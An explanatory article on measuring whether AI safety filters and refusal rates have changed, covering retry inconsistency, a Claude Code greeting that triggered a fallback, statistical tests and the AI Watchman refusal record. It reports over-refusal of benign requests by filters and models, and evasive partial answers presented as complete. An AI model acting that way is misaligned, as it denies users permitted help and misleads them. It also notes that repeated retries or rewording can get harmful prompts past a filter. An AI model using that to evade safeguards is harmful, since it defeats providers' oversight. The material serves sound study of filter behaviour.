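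The answers varied most on requests near the boundary of what the models would do, and this pattern is more likely to generalize than the percentages are. Larsen identified prompts about copyrighted material by keyword and found that 89% of them were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label. None of the 15 prompts about self-harm was unstable. One would expect this if a threshold divides requests by their apparent harm and small random differences push the closest ones across it.

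Inconsistency also helps attackers, who can keep trying. If the filter blocks a harmful prompt with probability p on each independent try, an attacker needs 1/(1 − p) tries on average to get it through, or two tries at p = 0.5 and ten at p = 0.9. Among prompts that a model complied with at least once, Larsen found that the median expected number of tries was two. A provider can counter this by watching for accounts that repeatedly send risky requests, as OpenAI does.

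### Whether rewording helps

Anthropic's help page advises Fable users that editing a flagged message before retrying "often helps". A classifier learns from examples of text, so two sentences with the same meaning can get different scores. Anthropic includes paraphrases and translations in training, which should reduce this effect. Translating a request replaces nearly every token, so its score depends on how well the training covered the new language.

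An edited message may pass for reasons unrelated to the edit. A prompt with p = 0.5 passes half the time when the user resends it unchanged. Someone who edits the message after every block will see many successes and may conclude that a particular word caused the blocks. Campbell and colleagues' rewording of cybersecurity prompts has the same weakness.

A tester can separate the two explanations by sending both wordings several times in the same period. If the filter blocks the original in nine tries out of ten and the new version in one out of ten, the wording almost certainly matters. If it blocks each about half the time, the user probably got lucky on the retry. The tester also has to check that the two versions ask for the same thing, and reasonable people may disagree about that.

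### One block with several outcomes

Users can see different results even when the filter's verdict is the same. Automatic switching to a weaker model is on by default for Fable users, but they can turn it off. On the API, developers have to set up the fallback themselves. Even then, according to Anthropic's developer guide, the request comes back as a refusal if the fallback model is overloaded or the customer has used up its allowance for that model. A flagged question about protein that the weaker model would usually answer might therefore be refused at a busy hour.

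How someone runs a tool can also matter. In seconds0's automated test, a block in Claude Code appeared as an error message about a likely usage policy violation. Other Claude Code users that month reported being switched to Opus 4.8 instead. A tester who compares surfaces should therefore record whether the filter triggered separately from what the user received, because an overloaded fallback model could otherwise look like a stricter filter.

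### The "hello" case

The classifier may also be reading text that the user can't see. In June 2026 several people reported that Fable's filter had triggered on a greeting in Claude Code. Claburn quoted a bug report from Mike Famulare, a research scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling. Famulare wrote that the filter switched him to Opus 4.8 "on the first turn of essentially every session on my account". In one of those sessions he had typed only "hello!", and the model hadn't read any files or used any tools.

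Claude Code sent much more than the greeting. Each request also contains the tool's system prompt, descriptions of the available tools and the names of any MCP servers, which are outside tools and data sources the user has connected. *Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026), a post by Hyrax, a company that sells automated code review, says that Famulare blamed this hidden text. One of his servers had "Global Burden of Disease" in its name, which a biology classifier might well have scored as a sign of work on epidemics.

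This explanation is plausible because Anthropic's checks cover everything the model reads, and it also fits seconds0's results. All 60 questions on mathematics, philosophy, econometrics and computer security passed in Claude Code, so the tool's standard instructions can't trigger the filter every time on their own. Something about Famulare's set-up or account must have caused the different result, unless Anthropic changed the filter or the tool between the two tests.

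The public evidence doesn't establish that the server names were the cause. Hyrax doesn't report that Famulare disconnected the servers and tried again, which would have tested this. His user account may also have mattered. *Claude Fable 5*, an article on the Italian technology site ilSoftware.it, reports that several observers suspected the filter used users' chat histories and profiles. It also reports that Anthropic hadn't published full technical details. An Anthropic spokesperson told The Register that the safeguards were too strict, but that doesn't show what triggered them in Famulare's sessions.

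*Fable 5's Secret Sabotage* (2026) reports that a developer typed "hi" in Claude Code and got a greeting back before the conversation switched to Opus 4.8. The article says several users reproduced this. If some of them had no medical servers connected, server names can't explain every case. Because the switch came after the reply, an output classifier may have triggered it, rather than the input classifier that Famulare blamed.

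The reports also disagree on how often the greeting failed. Hyrax describes a bare "hello" triggering the filter in six sessions in a row, while the passage Claburn quotes mentions one session containing only that word. If the six tries were independent, chance is an unlikely explanation. A prompt with a 50% chance of being blocked would be blocked six times in a row only one time in 64, so the hidden text or the account probably pushed the score well past the threshold. But if Claude Code reused routing decisions, as Anthropic's API can, six identical sessions within an hour might reflect a single decision.

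Famulare could have distinguished between these explanations by sending "hello!" several times each with the servers connected, with them disconnected, and with them connected under neutral names. He could then have repeated the test from a colleague's account with the same set-up. If the blocks had stopped when he renamed the servers, the names would have been the cause. If they had continued on his account but not on his colleague's, the account would have been the likelier cause.

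It's probably too late to run that test on the June system. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* reported in July that Anthropic had removed most of Claude Code's standing instructions because newer models worked better with fewer. Typing "hello!" into Claude Code today therefore sends the classifier different text than it did in June, even with the same servers connected.

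## Telling a real change from chance

In June 2026 Timothy B. Lee of Understanding AI got a fallback for "What is protein?" and, later that week, a normal answer. Anthropic had said it was working on false positives, but these two results alone don't establish that it corrected its filter in between.

But an unchanged filter could have produced the same two verdicts. If it blocked the question with probability p = 0.5 all week, the chance of a block followed by an answer was 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. At p = 0.1, the chance was 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%. A filter that went from always blocking the question to never blocking it would give this sequence every time. The two verdicts are therefore weak evidence of a change and don't rule out chance.

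Lee could have learned more by asking several times each day. Suppose the filter had blocked every try on the first day and none on the second. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would divide the verdicts at least this unevenly. That probability, called the p-value, is 100% with one try a day, 33% with two, 10% with three and 2.9% with four. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if the p-value is below 5%, so Lee would have needed at least four tries a day. Even then, he would have shown a change for only one question on one account.

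### Building a panel

To find out whether a filter has changed more broadly, a tester needs many prompts, all finalized before the first run. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) used 141 prompts about protein design. They finalized the wording before testing any model, then sent each prompt five times to each of 19 models, with the same temperature and system prompt throughout.

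Building the panel from users' complaints can make an unchanged filter look as if it has improved. Suppose a tester collects 100 prompts that the filter blocked once, and each has a block probability of 0.5. On the next run about 50 will pass, and none can change from passed to blocked because all 100 started out blocked. The tester can avoid this by discarding the verdicts used to choose the prompts and rerunning the whole panel for the "before" measurement. Lee's comparison has the same weakness if he went back to the question because the filter had blocked it.

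Each prompt needs several tries, because one verdict may not be typical. For one small model at temperature 1, Larsen found that a single answer matched the majority verdict of five tries 90.3% of the time, and the majority of three tries matched it 94.8% of the time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains why extra tries help less and less. With n prompts and K tries of each, the variance of the average result is

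(V_prompts + V_tries / K) / n

where V_prompts is the variation between prompts and V_tries is the random variation between tries of the same prompt. Extra tries reduce only the second part. In Miller's example, a second try cuts the total variance by a third, and no number of tries can cut it by more than two thirds. Extra tries are worth more in a before-and-after comparison, because the same prompts appear on both sides and much of the variation between them cancels out.

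Everything else has to stay the same between runs, starting with whether the tester uses the website or the API. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, a 2026 study of how AI models rate pseudo-scientific claims, Claude Opus 4.1 refused to score a contested statement about human populations in all 15 runs on the website but scored it through the API. A tester who used the website in June and the API in July could have recorded a fall in refusals from 100% to zero when only the means of access had changed.

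System prompts can matter just as much. Weidener and colleagues retested 36 of their prompts under four other system prompts. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for two Anthropic models, but by 27 to 87 points for three models from other companies.

A finding of "no change" also applies only to the settings the tester used. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small open model on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful, then tested whether it would seek more power or resources than its task needed. With step-by-step reasoning on, the model gave acceptable answers about as often as a version trained only on good advice. With reasoning off, its rate of acceptable answers was 30 percentage points lower.

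The tester should shuffle the prompts and spread each run over several days, so that one busy hour or faulty server doesn't skew all the results for one topic. On Anthropic's API, the tester should wait more than an hour before repeating a conversation, because the system may reuse an earlier routing decision.

### The drift statistic

Once the panel has run before and after a suspected change, the simplest summary is the share of prompts whose outcome differs. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, call this a behavioural drift statistic:

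D = Pr[g_before(x) ≠ g_after(x)]

Here x is a request and g is its outcome, such as an answer, a refusal or a fallback. If the outcome changes between June and July for 15 of the 400 prompts in a panel, D is 15/400, or 3.75%.

D is usually above zero even if nothing has changed. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran the same Llama model twice on about 25,000 benchmark questions with identical software and hardware. The score changed from right to wrong, or the reverse, on 1.3% of the questions. When they changed the hardware or the serving software, which in theory shouldn't affect the answers, the figure rose to as much as 2.8%. Kaplan cites an earlier study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, in which repeated runs of the same version differed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time.

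The tester therefore has to run the panel at least twice in each period. The difference between two June runs shows how much the outcomes vary without a change to the filter, a comparison Kaplan calls a null test. Suppose, for example, that a filter never blocks 380 of the 400 prompts and blocks each of the other 20 half the time. Two runs will then disagree on about ten prompts, so D will be about 2.5%. A difference of 2.5% between June and July would be no sign of a change, but if the difference were 7.5%, something other than the usual variation would probably account for the extra five points.

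Two runs on one afternoon may understate the usual variation. Kaplan's results for the same unmodified model differed by up to about three points between server instances. Spreading the baseline runs over a week or two makes the comparison fairer but gives the provider more time to change the filter before the baseline is complete.

A high D doesn't show whether the filter became stricter or looser. If a retuned filter stops blocking 15 biology questions and starts blocking 15 chemistry questions, the block rate stays the same while D rises. Abbas and colleagues use D to find requests that need inspection and don't treat a nonzero value as a failure, since the new outcomes may be better. D also doesn't show whether accuracy fell. Kübler and colleagues report that two compressed versions of the Llama model changed 8.7% and 9.0% of the scores, but only the second was significantly less accurate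 than the original.

### Testing for a stricter or looser filter

To find the direction of a change, the tester can compare the number of prompts that went from blocked to answered with the number that went the other way. The statistician Quinn McNemar published a test for such paired results in 1947. These invented figures show how it works for a panel of 400 prompts:

| | Answered in July | Blocked in July |
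|---|---|---|
| Answered in June | 365 | 3 |
| Blocked in June | 12 | 20 |

The test uses only the 15 prompts whose verdicts changed. If the filter is the same in both months, a changed verdict is equally likely to have gone in either direction, like a coin toss. The chance of 12 or more heads in 15 tosses is

(455 + 105 + 15 + 1) / 32,768 = 1.76%

Doubling this to include equally uneven splits in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.035, meaning that an unchanged filter would produce a split at least this uneven about 3.5% of the time. This differs from the probability that the filter is unchanged, which also depends on how likely a change was in the first place.

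Pairing makes a large difference here, because a tester who compared only the totals, 32 prompts blocked in June and 23 in July, would get a p-value of about 0.21. But the paired result is fragile. If one of the 12 prompts had changed in the other direction, the split would have been 11 to 4 and the p-value about 0.12. With five or fewer changed verdicts, even a completely one-sided split can't be significant at the 5% level.

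Kübler and colleagues test only whether a model got worse, so they don't double the probability. A tester who wants to know only whether a filter has become looser could do the same, but has to choose that direction before seeing the results. Otherwise they can pick whichever direction the results favor, which makes the true false-alarm rate twice what they report.

Since unchanged verdicts don't count, Kübler and colleagues also recommend removing prompts that are unlikely to change. They ran the original model ten times, with some randomness, on a benchmark of 12,032 questions, and the score never varied on 5,604 of them. The remaining questions still captured most of the changes that appeared when they compressed the model. For a filter, this would mean keeping mainly prompts close to the threshold. Such a panel could detect a small shift in the threshold with fewer prompts, but it might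 miss a rewritten policy that allows questions the filter had always blocked. The panel should therefore also include some prompts that the filter always allows or always blocks.

Weidener and colleagues compared successive versions of Claude Opus by applying McNemar's test to individual tries. They also counted the prompts whose majority verdict over five tries changed. Between versions 4.5 and 4.6, none of the 141 majority verdicts changed. Version 4.7 refused 23 prompts that 4.6 had answered and answered none that 4.6 had refused. If both directions were equally likely, all 23 changes would go the same way about once in four million comparisons. Of the 23 prompts, 21 were about ordinary human proteins. These results combine refusals by the model with any filtering by Anthropic. They compare named versions, but the same method would work for a silent update.

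### Prompts on the same topic

The calculation treats each changed verdict as a separate coin toss. Suppose that all 12 newly answered prompts in the invented example were about proteins. A single server fault could have affected them all, and they would then count as one chance event, not 12. Shuffling the prompts makes this less likely, but even if the filter really had changed, the tester would still have evidence about only one topic. Anthropic might have trained the classifier to allow protein questions and left it just as strict on viruses.

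A rough formula shows how much information related prompts provide. If n prompts come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent prompts. With 400 prompts in groups of ten and an illustrative correlation of 0.3, that is only 108. Miller found a strong effect of this kind in DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages made the margin of error three times as wide, as if the test had about a ninth as many independent questions.

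Rewordings of one question are especially closely related. Kaplan had a separate AI model write six versions of each question, but he counted the question as the unit of evidence. To calculate margins of error, he repeatedly drew questions at random, each with all six versions, and measured how much the result varied between draws.

A tester can make a similar check by counting kinds of task instead of prompts. The 23 prompts that Opus 4.7 newly refused covered seven kinds. Counting each kind once gives seven changes in the same direction, which chance would produce 1.6% of the time. This is still reasonably good evidence of a change, but it's much weaker than the one-in-four-million probability from counting every prompt separately.

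### How many prompts are enough

A panel also has to be large enough to detect the change that the tester cares about. The usual target is 80% power, meaning that a real change of the chosen size would give a significant result in 80% of tests. If the block rate goes from p₁ to p₂, and the tester sends a separate set of independent prompts once each in each period, the number needed per period is about

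n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For four illustrative changes, each of which halves the block rate, the formula gives:

| Block rate before | Block rate after | Prompts per period |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | About 80 |
| 5% | 2.5% | About 900 |
| 1% | 0.5% | About 4,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | About 47,000 |

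An outsider with a modest budget can therefore detect a large change in a filter when it blocks many of the panel's prompts, as happened with a biology panel sent to Fable in June. Detecting the same relative improvement on everyday requests, which the filter rarely blocks, takes hundreds of times as many prompts. If the prompts are related, even more are needed. For example, 900 would become about 3,300 with the groups of ten above.

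Sending the same panel in both periods reduces the number of prompts needed. For a paired test, a tester needs roughly 7.85 × D / d² prompts, where d is the fall in the block rate and D is the drift statistic. Detecting a fall from 5% to 2.5% takes about 310 prompts if all the changed verdicts go in the same direction. If random variation changes another 2.5% of the verdicts, D doubles and the tester needs about 630. Software such as the Python library *evalci* (2026) can calculate this number, using simulation when the results of the two runs are linked.

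Small panels often produce large percentage changes that could be due to chance. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, GPT-5.1 Chat refused the statement about human populations in 6 of 20 runs in one round of testing and 3 of 20 in the next. The refusal rate halved, but Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.45. The runs don't show that the model stayed the same either, because by a rough calculation they are compatible with anything from a 10-percentage-point rise in refusals to a 40-point fall.

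For this reason, Kaplan reports how large a change could have gone unnoticed whenever he finds none. With his set of 35 harmful requests, he could reliably detect only shifts of at least 11 to 23 points. Halving the smallest detectable shift takes about four times as many requests.

### When the filter blocks nothing

If a tester sees no blocks in n independent tries after an update, they can be 95% confident that the true block rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true block rate is p, the chance of seeing no blocks in n tries is (1 − p)^n, and setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n.

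No blocks in 300 tries therefore means a rate below about 1%. To show that a filter blocks fewer than 0.05% of requests, a tester would need about 6,000 tries without a block. The exact formula is better for small numbers of tries. If Lee had asked "What is protein?" ten times after the apparent correction and received a normal answer each time, the block probability could still have been as high as 26%.

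The questions tested must also be the kind the claim is about. Repeating the protein question 300 times would put a limit on the block rate for that question alone. A limit for similar biology questions could come from trying 300 different ones, but neither test would measure how often the filter blocks chemistry questions.

### False alarms from repeated checks

Suppose a tester divides a panel into 52 categories and checks each one for changes every two weeks for a year. That makes 52 × 26 = 1,352 tests. At the 5% level, about 68 of them will give false alarms even if the company changes nothing. Exact tests on small counts give somewhat fewer, but a tester who publishes only the alarms could still make an unchanged filter appear to change constantly.

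The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% limit by the number of tests. For 1,352 tests the limit becomes 0.000037. A category then needs at least 16 changed verdicts, all in the same direction, to pass, so this correction misses many real changes. Holm's method is a little less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is over its limit. Both methods keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5%.

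The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. It suits a tester who wants a list of categories to examine further, while Holm's method suits one who plans to accuse a company of a silent update. *evalci* can apply either method to every comparison, including those a researcher might prefer not to report. The p-value of 0.035 in the worked example would be significant if the tester had planned only that comparison, but not after any of these corrections if it were the lowest of 52 categories.

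Testing repeatedly as results accumulate causes the same problem even with a single category. If a tester makes 26 independent comparisons and stops at the first p-value below 5%, the chance of a false alarm is 74%. A sequential test allows for this. In one simple version, the tester starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.6 whenever a prompt goes from blocked to answered, and multiplies it by 0.4 whenever one goes the other way. If the filter hasn't changed and the two directions are equally likely, the score stays the same on average, and the chance that it will ever reach 20 is at most 5%. The tester can therefore check the score after every result and report that the filter has loosened as soon as it reaches 20.

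In the worked example, the 12 changes in one direction and three in the other would bring the score to about 18, just short of 20. The score could have passed 20 earlier if the three reversals came late. Sequential tests let the tester check the results at any time, but they usually need somewhat more data than a single planned test. Each comparison also needs a fresh pair of runs. If the tester compares every new run with the same June baseline, an unusually high number of blocks in June will make the filter look looser in every later month.

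Monitoring projects can also set a very high threshold for raising an alarm. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 commercial AI services for more than four months. Testing at the 5% significance level could have produced over 25,000 false alarms. The researchers instead flagged a change only when their measure was high in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average for that service. Such a high threshold prevents most false alarms but can miss small changes.

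A tester can also check an alarm by running the category again. If the second comparison is independent of the first and uses the same 5% level, only about 3 of the 68 false alarms in the illustration would recur. But the old filter may no longer be available by then. New tries in July can show that the first July run was unusual, but they can't correct an unusual June run. The tester therefore has to collect extra baseline runs in June, before any sign of a change, and set some aside for the second comparison.

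## Long-running records of refusals

A tester without a baseline from before a change may be able to use one from someone who has sent the same prompts for months and kept the answers. Public records of this kind mostly track refusals by the main model, but tracking a safety filter for a year would raise the same problems.

### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

The best-known early comparison, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), covers only the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. In one test, the researchers sent the models 100 sensitive questions that they should not answer directly, and labelled every reply by hand. GPT-4 answered 21 of the questions in March and 5 in June, while the number GPT-3.5 answered rose from 2 to 8.

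The paper doesn't report how many questions changed, but its totals limit the possible results of a paired test. For GPT-4, the p-value is at most about 0.0025, so chance is an unlikely explanation. For GPT-3.5, it is between 0.03 and 0.11, depending on how many of the two questions answered in March were among the eight answered in June.

Since the models should have declined all 100 questions, this test measures false negatives. In a test closer to ordinary requests, Chen and colleagues sent 1,506 multiple-choice questions from US opinion polls, and GPT-4's response rate fell from 97.6% for the March version to 22.1% for the June version. For example, the March version gave a view on whether the United States would become less important in the world, while the June version replied that as an AI it had no personal opinions. GPT-3.5 still answered almost everything, but 27% of its answers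 changed between versions, far more than between repeated runs of a single version.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the paper showed a change in GPT-4's behaviour, not its capabilities, though many readers had taken it as proof that the model had got worse. A model acquires its capabilities in a long, expensive first stage of training, which companies don't repeat for an existing model. Later fine-tuning is cheaper and more frequent, and it affects which of those capabilities the model uses for a given prompt.

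Narayanan and Kapoor's best example was a test of whether GPT-4 could recognise prime numbers. The first version of Chen and colleagues' paper used only primes. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 non-primes, they found that the March model almost always guessed "prime" and the June model almost always guessed "not prime", so neither could do the task. Chen and colleagues have since added non-primes, and GPT-4's accuracy still falls, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. However, the two sets of non-primes differ because Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with small factors, which are easier to rule out.

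The distinction between behaviour and capability matters much less for refusals. If a model can explain proteins but declines to, the student still has no explanation, and a record of refusals should detect that change in behaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that changes in behaviour can break products that depend on a model. But their criticism of the prime test also applies to refusals, because a panel made up only of forbidden requests, or only of ordinary ones, can't distinguish a more accurate filter from one that blocks more or less of everything. In slides from October 2023, they also ask whether a test measures something about the model or only about the prompt. A record of refusals applies only to the wordings in it, and a slightly different wording might still get an answer.

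The 2023 study by Chen and colleagues compared two dated snapshots of GPT-4 that OpenAI offered side by side, so it isn't evidence of a silent update, although people cite it as one. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), for example, write in *Test Before You Deploy* that the share of GPT-4's code that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10% "without any version change".

### AI Watchman

The most detailed public record of refusals over time is AI Watchman. Dai, Lurie and colleagues built it to detect changes that companies don't announce, and describe it in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025). They started with 401 topics on which the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, publishes research, and added 20 that Chinese authorities censor heavily. For each of the 421 topics, they selected up to ten Wikipedia pages, which gave them 3,121 different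 pages in total. They used a fixed version of each page so that later edits couldn't affect the results, and had the pages translated into Chinese.

Every two weeks, the system sends each page, preceded by the words "repeat after me:", to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and to the Chinese model DeepSeek. It also sends the text every week to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate classifier that flags harmful content. The system counts a reply as a refusal if it contains an error code or one of a list of phrases, such as "I can't repeat". Dai and colleagues compiled the list by reading each model's replies from its first run.

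| System | Average refusal or flag rate, summer 2025 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.2% |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek, English | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek, Chinese | 2.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% |

Nearly all these requests are harmless because they only ask a model to copy an encyclopedia, so many of the refusals are probably mistakes under the companies' published policies. For instance, the moderation endpoint flagged a biography of Joe Biden as violent because it described the car accident that killed his first wife and daughter. The averages also combine subjects with very different refusal rates. DeepSeek refused about 31% of pages on the sensitive Chinese topics, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.

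### How many pages are behind each rise

Dai and colleagues highlight two changes that OpenAI hadn't announced. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic "Israel Global Image" rose from 20% to 60%. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from 0% to 20%, and about a week later GPT-4.1's rate on the same topic reached 30%.

These percentages look dramatic because each topic has at most ten pages. The paired test from the previous section gives the lowest p-value each rise could have, assuming that no page changed in the other direction:

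| Rise | Pages refused | Lowest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Israel, GPT-4.1 | About 2, then about 6 | 0.125 |
| Abortion, GPT-5 | 0, then 2 | 0.5 |
| Abortion, GPT-4.1 | Up to 3 | 0.25 |

None of them would be statistically significant even if Dai and colleagues had chosen that one topic in advance, and they were tracking 421 topics. The Israel comparison also relies on an incomplete first run. GPT-4.1's run of 18 August covered only 2,650 of the 3,774 entries in a complete run, which counts a page once for each topic it belongs to. The 20% could have been one page out of five, and some of the later refusals could have been on pages missing from the first run.

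An incomplete run can show a large jump in the refusal rate even when the model hasn't changed. DeepSeek refused about 2.5% of English entries in five complete runs, then 4.66% in an incomplete run of 1,480 entries on 29 August. Its verdict changed on only seven English pages over the whole period, far too few to explain the jump, so the incomplete run must have contained a higher share of pages that DeepSeek refused anyway. A tester can avoid this error by comparing only the pages that appear in both runs.

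The change in GPT-5's total is more likely to be real, because the total covers every topic. GPT-5 refused 29 entries in a complete run on 15 August and 44 in another on 2 September. If every changed verdict were a new refusal, the rise would be very unlikely to be due to chance. But GPT-5 gave mixed verdicts on 62 pages at some point that summer. If about that many verdicts had changed between these two runs, a net rise of 15 would have a p-value of roughly 0.07.

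### A hundred tries of the same page

Dai and colleagues knew that single verdicts are unreliable, so after the abortion results they sent four pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each:

| Page | Verdict in the regular runs | Explicit refusals in 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| "History of abortion" | Regularly refused | 100 |
| "Abortion" | Newly refused | 88 |
| "Anti-abortion movements" | Not refused | 75 |
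| "Skilled worker" | Not refused | 0 |

In the other 12 tries of "Abortion", the model did not openly refuse but still failed to repeat the page. Dai and colleagues conclude from these results that abortion-related refusals probably increased.

The reruns show that GPT-4.1 refused most of these requests at the time. They are weaker evidence that refusals had increased, because nobody had sent the pages 100 times in August. The regular runs give a little information about the earlier rate. If GPT-4.1 had explicitly refused "Abortion" 88% of the time all along, two complete runs in a row would both have recorded a pass only 1.4% of the time, which favours a real change. But Dai and colleagues picked the page because its verdict had changed, and 173 pages got mixed verdicts from GPT-4.1 over the summer. With that many pages, a few unlikely sequences will occur by chance.

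"Anti-abortion movements" is harder to explain. With a 75% chance of refusal, one pass is unremarkable, but three in a row would happen only one time in 64. GPT-4.1 may have become stricter after the last regular run, or the reruns may have differed from the regular runs in some other way. The regular runs used OpenAI's batch service, which processes requests in bulk, but the paper doesn't report which service handled the reruns.

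All four tests used GPT-4.1, so the rise from 0% to 20% on GPT-5 is still based on one verdict for each of two pages. The paper also includes no reruns of the Israel pages.

### Refusals that mention length

GPT-4.1 often refused to repeat a page because of its length. From 15 August, Dai and colleagues cut the page to 19,000 characters after such a refusal and tried again. Even so, length was the stated reason for 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals and 5.2% of GPT-5's.

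Without them, GPT-4.1's average refusal rate falls from 3.9% to about 1.2%, and GPT-5's from 1.2% to about 1.1%. Dai and colleagues take the original gap as confirming OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 refuses less. By this rough calculation, most of the gap comes from GPT-4.1's refusals to copy long texts, which have little to do with safety.

However, a tester can't delete every refusal that mentions length, because the stated reason may not be the real one. GPT-4.1 declined to repeat the article "Persecution of Uyghurs in China" on the grounds that it was very long, but also called it sensitive in the same reply. It successfully repeated a longer article in over 380 cases.

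"Skilled worker" is also a weaker control because the paper doesn't report whether that page is as long as the abortion pages. A better control would be an equally long article on an uncontroversial subject. If GPT-4.1 refused that one too, length might explain why it refused the abortion pages.

### Was the moderation endpoint constant?

Dai and colleagues report that OpenAI's moderation endpoint stayed constant between public updates, while the four other systems changed. Yet their table of inconsistent verdicts lists 92 pages (2.95%) on which the endpoint gave different answers at different times, compared with 62 for GPT-5.

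The contradiction probably arises because the record includes results from two published versions of the endpoint. The results labelled July 2024 come from an older version, which flagged only 12 entries. The current version flagged 89 or 90 in every complete run from June to September 2025. Most of the 92 pages must therefore be ones that the old version passed and the new one flags.

The endpoint was very stable within summer 2025. The count went from 90 to 89 in August and back to 90 two weeks later, so at least one verdict changed without an announced update. More may have changed, since opposite changes cancel out in the total. Someone who used the 2.95% to measure ordinary variation between runs would greatly overestimate that variation and could dismiss a real change as chance.

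### Guesses about the cause

Dai and colleagues suggest that both rises might reflect OpenAI's reaction to political pressure, but acknowledge that they can only speculate. They point to news coverage of ceasefire talks in Gaza, which increased in late August, and to a bill Texas lawmakers passed on 3 September that lets private individuals sue distributors of abortion medication.

The timing is poor evidence for this. Pew studies these topics because the public debates them, so a rise on almost any of them will coincide with some relevant event. GPT-5 and the moderation endpoint also showed no rise on Israel, which seems to count against a company-wide policy. Dai and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have been trying out a new policy on one model. That is possible, but in that case the absence of a rise wouldn't weaken the theory, even though a rise would support it.

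A less political explanation is that GPT-5 refused both abortion pages because of a stricter rule on medical instructions, unrelated to Texas. Its replies cited "potentially dangerous procedural details" and medical instructions or dosages. Models' stated reasons are unreliable, as the length refusals show, but this explanation would be easy to test by sending GPT-5 equally detailed pages about other medical procedures. If it refused those too, the Texas bill would be an unlikely cause. The political explanation would become more plausible if it refused only pages about abortion.

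### Keeping the scoring the same

A long record also depends on the scorer, meaning whatever labels replies as refusals. If the scorer changes, or the replies change in a way it can't score correctly, the record will show a trend that isn't real.

In the 2023 coding test, for example, GPT-4's success rate collapsed or improved between March and June depending on how the same replies were scored. Chen and colleagues first counted a program as a success only if it ran exactly as GPT-4 delivered it. The June version had started adding formatting marks around its code, which made the programs fail. Once the researchers removed the marks, the success rate was 52% in March and 70% in June.

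Lists of refusal phrases can become outdated because models change how they refuse. In March 2023, GPT-4 took a whole paragraph to explain why it wouldn't answer an inappropriate question, but by June it gave only a one-sentence apology. AI Watchman needed an almost entirely new list of phrases when it moved from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, so the two models' refusal rates were measured with different lists.

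Suppose a model refuses the same 40 prompts out of 1,000 in June and July, but ten of the July refusals use wording that isn't on the list. The recorded refusal rate falls from 4% to 3%, and because all ten verdicts changed in the same direction, the paired test gives a p-value of 0.002. The test can rule out chance as the cause of the drop, but it can't identify the scoring error that produced it.

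The tester should store every reply in full so that, when they update the phrase list, they can apply it to the old replies and recalculate the whole record. They should also read a random sample of replies from each run without knowing the date, including some that the scorer counted as answers. Using an AI model as the judge reduces the dependence on exact phrases, but if the judge is a hosted model, its provider may change or retire it. Before switching to a new judge, the tester has to score a batch of stored replies with both the old and new ones.

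Control prompts, which either every model answers or every model refuses, catch some of the remaining errors. If the recorded result for one suddenly changes, the fault is probably in the scorer or the connection. AI Watchman used "Skilled worker" as a control, but only in the reruns.

### Answers that only look complete

Some replies contain no refusal and still don't do what the user asked. In February 2025, DeepSeek refused to repeat Wikipedia's page on Taiwan in English. In April it replied with a different text that described Taiwan as an "inalienable part of China". Searching for refusal phrases would have classified the first reply as a refusal and the second as an answer, wrongly suggesting that DeepSeek had become more open.

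*Refusal Steering* (2025) documents similar evasions by other Chinese models, which change the subject, leave out information or substitute an account that matches the government's position. On non-political requests, GPT-5 sometimes offers a summary or a version with parts removed, and some models agree to repeat a page, then stop partway through and ask whether to continue. Dai and colleagues leave all such replies out of AI Watchman's refusal rates. Because OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give safe partial answers instead of flat refusals, its low 1.2% refusal rate could partly reflect a change in style.

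Dai and colleagues decided not to add detection of these replies to their regular runs because it took too much manual work. But the correct answer to their "repeat after me" prompts is the page itself, so software could calculate how much of the original text appears in each reply and set aside anything below, say, 90% for a person to read. This would find both replaced and truncated pages.

Ordinary questions have no single correct answer to compare with, so the tester could list in advance the points a complete answer should cover. For "How do viruses get into cells?", the list might include attachment to the cell's surface and entry through the membrane. If the model stopped mentioning entry through the membrane in July, the tester would record a partial refusal, even if the reply was fluent and polite.

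### Prompts that age

Even when the prompts stay fixed, refusals can change because newer models have newer training data. GPT-5 declined to repeat Wikipedia's "Tech bro" page because it contained recent claims about real people that the model couldn't verify. A later model whose training data covers those events might repeat the page without any change in policy. This is particularly likely with news-related prompts.

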